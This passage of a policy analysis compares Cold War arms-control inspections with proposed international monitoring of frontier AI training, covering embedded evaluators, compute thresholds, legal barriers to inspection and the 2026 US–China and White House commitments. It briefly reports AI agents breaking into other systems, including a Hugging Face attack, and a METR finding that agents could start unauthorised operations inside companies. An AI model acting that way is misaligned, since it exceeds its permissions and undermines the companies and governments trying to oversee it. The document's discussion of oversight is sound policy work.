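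| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, announced in November | OpenAI's internal tests of how models behave after training | Only those tests |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the first of these exercises, concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them hard to stop. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices.

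The October agreement gave METR more independence. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval to publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports.

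OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and discussions with engineers, depending on the evaluation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, whereas a Stockholm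 inspector could explain these only in the report to other governments.

Evaluators who stay for months can see things that a two-day visit would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells embedded evaluations, but the dates of the attack support its point. If an AI agreement allowed inspections only at the end of a run, they would come too late to catch such behaviour when it arose.

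In other respects the evaluators have fewer rights than the four American officers near Minsk had in 1987. The companies choose them and agree the scope beforehand, and no rule obliges a company to admit any team. The companies also know the people they admit, whereas a government inspector from a rival country would be a much greater risk to trade secrets. This experience therefore shows only that laboratories can admit outsiders without stopping work.

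### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

A threshold of 10^26 operations covers a certain kind of model only as long as developers need that much compute to train it, and they need less every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The estimate stops in 2023, so it is only a rough guide to the present rate.

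At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, about 23 times fewer. The reduction would be six-fold at the slow end of the range and almost 150-fold at the fast end. A site with 10,000 chips, which would need 331 days for the original run, could train the equivalent model in 15 days without having to notify anyone. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push more ordinary runs above 10^26, so governments would receive more notices each year, and each notice would be a weaker sign of danger.

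Baker recommends updating the threshold so that it continues to cover high-risk development. If every state had to agree to each update, this could be as hard as updating the Vienna Document. An AI document could avoid the problem by including a schedule that halves the threshold every eight months unless the states decide otherwise. A government that wanted to keep the old threshold would then have to persuade the others.

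A falling threshold would eventually reach the limits of detection. On the same schedule, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about 27 months. A site of 10,000 chips can complete a run of that size in 33 days, and satellites may not find smaller sites. From that point, governments would depend mainly on knowing where the chips had gone, and a registry begun only then would have to account for several years of sales.

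## Whether a political commitment could carry AI monitoring

The longer governments wait to register AI chips, the more past sales they will have to trace. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would grow by a factor of 1.4 in the 104 days that the Stockholm Document took to come into effect, and by a factor of more than 10 in the 721 days that the CFE Treaty took.

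A political commitment saves this time only after negotiators have agreed on a text. The Stockholm conference lasted 32 months, and AI capacity would grow about 24-fold in that many months. Governments that wanted to move quickly would have to start with rules they could write in weeks.

### The case for the form

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which came out of a 2023 workshop organised by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, makes the fullest argument for starting small. It recommends crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels that show where content came from, joint exercises, and sharing of datasets and tests. It argues that such measures are easier to negotiate than treaties and attract governments that would not put their full credibility behind a treaty. States can also easily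 change or drop them, and can build them into formal rules later.

Only part of this matches the European experience. The Stockholm governments did publicly stake their credibility, but the Vienna Document proved very hard to modify. The workshop's list also has no equivalent of an inspection on demand. Several participants worked for AI companies, which have an interest in voluntary measures, although the paper states that it does not represent their employers' views. The paper does answer one common objection well. Research on safety is largely separate from research on performance, so governments can share the first and keep the second to themselves.

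A political document could also let inspectors test their methods before a treaty depended on them. An obvious one to test is the power-meter method, which has not yet been tried on a real data centre. Companies in several countries could volunteer sites, and the hosts could run a training job during some visits and try to hide it. If inspectors found the job in all of 20 such trials, negotiators could be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate was at least 86 per cent, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. To show a rate of at least 95 per cent with the same confidence, they would need 59 successes without a failure. Volunteers could supply that many trials in a year or two, and a failure would not harm any country's security.

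Ease of revision is a weaker argument for a political commitment, because it depends more on the voting rule than on legal status. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty, but its members can change its lists of chemicals without ratifying the change. A change recommended by the executive council takes effect if no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference can decide by a two-thirds majority. In 2019 the members added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists, with effect from June 2020. The Vienna Document is only politically binding, yet its thresholds have not changed since 1992.

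An American president could also adopt a political document without asking the Senate, whereas a treaty needs 67 votes there if every senator attends. But a promise to admit inspectors to a private data centre would probably need a new law. Passing one normally takes 60 senators to end debate, seven fewer than a treaty needs, and also a majority in the House of Representatives.

### What a government can promise about a private company

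In 1986 every tank in the zone belonged to a government that had adopted the Stockholm Document. Most developers of large AI models, however, are private, as Shoker and colleagues point out. A government can therefore promise only the access to them that its law allows.

American law makes notification fairly easy and inspection hard. The 2023 executive order on reporting large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry. A president could probably use the act again to collect the facts for a notice to other governments, though Congress has to renew its main powers periodically. The act gives those powers only to American officials, so foreign inspectors could not use it.

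Entering a building raises constitutional questions. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. The Senate applied this principle to international inspectors when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. If the owner of a declared plant refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant. A challenge inspection, which another state demands because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

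That condition reverses the Stockholm rule that a dispute over the reasons for an inspection could not delay it. An American judge would have to weigh those reasons before the team could enter, and a rival government would have to reveal some of its intelligence to justify the inspection. Congress also allowed the president to refuse any inspection under the convention that might threaten national security.

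The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and inspectors did not reach American commercial plants until 2000. Compulsory visits under a politically binding AI document would also need legislation, so they would face the same delay however quickly governments adopted the document.

Foreign inspectors in an American data centre would also raise an export control problem. Under American rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a Chinese inspector saw such material on a screen, even by accident, the host company could be in breach unless the government had issued a licence.

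The European Union has stronger powers over the models than over the buildings. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers do not give Chinese or American officials a right of entry. Europe has a precedent for inspectors who answer to no single state. Since 1958 the Euratom Treaty has entitled the Commission's inspectors to enter civil nuclear plants in the member states, including private ones.

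Chinese law leaves the decision to admit inspectors almost entirely to the state. The 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to co-operate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. Under the Data Security Law, a company may not give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Beijing could therefore open a company's data centre by an administrative decision, and the company could not refuse inspectors or invite them on its own.

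The same promise would therefore work differently in the two countries. China could carry it out at once, but other governments would wonder whether officials had prepared the site. An American company could go to court and delay inspectors for weeks, which a suspicious Chinese government might take for official obstruction. Washington could reduce the problem by making consent to inspection a condition of government contracts or of export licences for chips.

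### Secrets and the reward for cheating

AI companies would have reasons to resist monitoring. The United States once rejected a proposed system to verify the ban on biological weapons, partly because it feared for proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem through "managed access", which allows a host to cover equipment, switch off computer screens and let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms. That might protect a data centre's designs if inspectors needed only to count chips and read power meters. Checking the operator's logs would expose more, and anyone who copied the model weights could within minutes give a rival a model that took months to train.

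A government that hid an exercise from its neighbours in 1987 gained a few weeks of secrecy. The gain from hiding a training run depends on whether the agreement limits training or only requires notice of it. If states need only announce their runs, a government that hides one gains only secrecy, since it could have trained the model openly. If the agreement forbids runs above some size, a government that cheats may be the only one with a model that powerful.

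A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *G* be the gain from a run that nobody stops, *L* the loss if other states catch the run in time to stop it, and *p* the chance that they do. Cheating pays if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, that is, if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose also that breaking a treaty costs half as much again as breaking a political commitment:

| Gain compared with the loss from being caught | Detection needed to deter, political commitment | Detection needed to deter, treaty |
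|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 20% | 14% |
| Equal | 50% | 40% |
| Four times | 80% | 73% |
| Nine times | 90% | 86% |

The numbers are invented. In the earlier example of inspections guided by satellites, the chance of catching a hidden exercise was 63 per cent. That rate would be enough in the first two rows and too low in the last two, under either legal form. The model assumes that a government loses the benefit once it is caught. If it keeps the weights, which are easy to copy, inspectors who arrive after the training run has ended may not deter it at all.

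A political commitment would therefore work much better for disclosure requirements than for limits. A treaty would deter violations of limits slightly more, but it would still need far better detection than inspectors can now provide.

### What other security agreements suggest

Wasil and colleagues studied five arrangements for controlling dangerous technologies, in order to draw lessons for AI. They conclude that verification is essential and cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Their cases, and the Iran nuclear deal that they discuss under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), look like this when sorted by legal form:

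| Arrangement | Form | Inspections | How it failed or came under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Legal | None | Secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Legal | Yes | Syria used chemical weapons and lost some of its membership rights |
| New START | Legal | Yes | Russia stopped inspections |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, on exports of arms and sensitive technology | Political | None | Russia blocked updates to the control lists, according to its critics |
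| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political | Yes | The United States left in 2018, and Iran then gradually reduced its compliance |

All of the agreements ran into trouble, so the table gives little support to either legal or political commitments. Wasil and colleagues chose the cases for their subject matter, not to compare legal forms. The cases do separate the value of inspection from the value of law, because the IAEA at first confirmed that Iran was keeping a political commitment, while nobody could confirm whether the Soviet Union was keeping a legal one.

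In the two best-known cases of secret work, defectors exposed the Soviet programme and an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's in 2002, before inspectors had discovered either. An AI agreement would probably depend on insiders too. Protecting an engineer who breaks a confidentiality agreement to report a hidden run would require domestic law, because a political document cannot provide that protection.

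### Who would take part

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the largest data centres, but it would lack the neutral states that wanted inspections at Stockholm and used them. Each party would judge the other's conduct, and nobody else would receive the reports.

A larger group would include the countries that host data centres for foreign companies. Under the Stockholm rules, West Germany gave notice of American exercises on its soil. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could similarly announce foreign companies' training runs on their territory. Including host countries matters because companies rent computing power across borders. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should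 involve humans, Bessent says*.

Taiwan's absence would be the most awkward. Its factories make most of the most advanced AI chips, so a registry that tracked chips from manufacture would need its records, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a participating State. Taiwanese manufacturers could report to a technical body instead, but China would have to agree to that too.

China also has a reason to avoid a registry. Some of its chips may have arrived in breach of American export rules, and declaring them would show Washington how they got there. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American officials came to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, the Chinese delegation soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally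 saw American proposals for limits as "a trap".

Consensus would give each of these governments a veto over every update. Vetoes would do more damage to an AI document than they did to the Vienna Document, because a compute threshold becomes outdated within a few years. The states would have to agree on the schedule for lowering the threshold before they knew which of them it would hurt, since a government that was behind in AI development might later refuse any change that it thought would keep it behind.

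The American and Chinese armed forces already have a confidence-building arrangement. Since 1998 they have met to discuss incidents at sea and in the air, and every year they review how well both sides have followed the rules on encounters they agreed in 2014. They held this year's second working group meeting and annual meeting in Shanghai in November, the same week as a summit between the two presidents, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The talks have lasted, but China suspended them from August 2022 to early 2024, after the speaker of the American House of Representatives visited Taiwan. An AI channel of the same kind could close for reasons unrelated to AI, when both governments needed it.

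### The instruments of 2026

The two governments and the leading companies made several political commitments on AI in the autumn of 2026. None required a vote, but the governments and companies announced some before working out how to implement them.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

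The clause about models that break into other systems was a response to four such cases that Anthropic had disclosed and to incidents that OpenAI and Meta had reported from their own tests. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

On 3 December officials and the companies met to set deadlines. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the meeting, gives a deadline of 31 December 2026 for internal teams and external auditors, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, slightly less than the 104 days before the Stockholm rules took effect. But the Stockholm rules were complete by then. By 31 December the AI companies have to publish only a "roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls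 that monitor their models, according to the White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

The main difference is that in Stockholm each government made its promise to all the others, whereas the American companies made theirs at home, and no foreign government can ask about it or receive a report. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories set up no common auditor or testing method, so a lenient auditor and a strict one could both give good reports.

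#### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints the American and Chinese announcements together. They are nearly identical, but the Chinese text has "AI" instead of "SI" and says the next exchange will be "in" November rather than "by" November.

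The United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents before settling how it would work. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that they gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share. The Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity is also vague about what counts as unusual, but it requires a reply within 48 hours and requires both the request and the reply to go to every participating state.

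Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

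Domestic reporting is also slow. California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but normally allows them 15 days to do so. A government that relied on such reports could not answer another government within 48 hours.

The exchange due by November produced little that other governments could check. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release, human control, and a direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not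 be autonomous in "major military actions".

Neither government put the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI into a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should co-ordinate on safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons, but other governments know its content only from one minister's television interview.

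#### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry co-ordinate the speed of development, and that governments co-operate worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. The companies could carry out only the first proposal on their own, and it led to the evaluators' agreements of October and November. The second would need government help, because competitors who agree to slow down without a government's approval may break competition law. The third is a task for governments, and none formally proposed it that autumn.

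By Stockholm's standard, each of these instruments lacks something basic:

| Instrument | Who made the promise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, at home | Any duty to foreign governments; common thresholds; a common auditor |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | A definition of an incident; a deadline for replies; a starting date |
| Shenzhen understanding | Two presidents, orally | An agreed text; any way to check it |
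| Amodei's essay | One executive, with two others in support | Any commitment by a government |

### Supporters of a treaty and opponents of limits

Supporters of a binding treaty think these steps are far too weak. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would limit the scale of training and restrict some research, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to evade those limits. A treaty could oblige each state to pass laws that bind private laboratories, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, whereas a political document leaves this to each government's good will. US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, and said that this could not wait until 2027.

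This position has a timing problem. If danger is a year or two away, a treaty that takes four years to enter into force, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, would come too late. Supporters of the position can reply that two governments can ratify quickly if they are frightened enough, and that the INF Treaty took only 176 days to enter into force.

The United States, whose consent matters most, is among the opponents of limits. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", and in Shenzhen he spoke against "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent told CNBC that dangerous Chinese models were behind AI cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. If he is right, a limit that American companies obeyed and others evaded would leave the United States less safe. An expert told the Los Angeles Times that, as late as May, few American policymakers supported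 even formal talks with China on governing AI.

The United States and China object mainly to limits. A duty to announce large training runs would slow nobody down, though it would tell competitors when to expect a new model. Trump left some room for agreement. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that dialogue could still serve as a confidence-building measure.

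### Three designs

Governments could rely on a political document alone, wait for a treaty, or adopt a political document and negotiate a treaty while it operates.

| | Political only | Treaty only | Political first, then a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from text to effect | Weeks or months | About six months for two states, years for many | Weeks or months for disclosure, longer for the rest |
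| American approval | President alone, but a law for compulsory inspection | Two-thirds of the Senate, and usually a law as well | President first, Congress later |
| Foreign inspectors in private data centres | Only if the company consents, until the law changes | A duty for states, which they carry out through domestic law | Trials by consent, then a duty |
| Limits on training | Weak, because cheating pays | Possible if detection is good enough | Left to the treaty |
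| Most likely way to fail | Commitments stay vague, or a new president drops them | Ratification never comes | The first stage becomes permanent |

Waiting for a treaty makes sense only if governments want limits and are ready to agree on them. In December 2026 neither the United States nor China was ready. While they waited, they would not even have an agreed way to ask each other about an incident.

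A political document alone could work for notices and questions. It would be less reliable for inspections, because a company that admits foreign inspectors voluntarily can refuse them when a visit matters. The document would also depend heavily on the people who made it. Trump has two years left in office, and the United States withdrew from the Iran deal, which President Obama accepted without a Senate vote, less than three years after it was concluded. A later president can usually leave a treaty too, but normally has to give notice.

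The Iran deal is also the nearest precedent for the combined design. Under this political commitment, Iran would apply the Additional Protocol, a legal agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, before ratifying it, and would seek its parliament's ratification by October 2023. The United States had left the deal by then, Iran had stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and the deal never reached its legal stage. Inspectors still had about five years of wider access, which they would not have had if the governments had waited for ratification.

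A combined AI design should not leave everything difficult to the second stage. Its first document could require governments to give notice of very large training runs, report figures on declared data centres every few months, and answer questions about incidents, briefly at first and more fully within weeks. It could also provide for the trial inspections at volunteers' sites. Meanwhile, each government would ask its legislature for the power to admit foreign inspectors, because both a stronger political document and a treaty would require that power.

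The two governments could agree on a date, perhaps three years ahead, when the data exchange would lapse unless they renewed it or replaced it with a treaty. That would stop either of them from leaving an outdated text in place. The incident channel should have no such date, because Washington and Beijing would need it most if the negotiations on everything else had failed.
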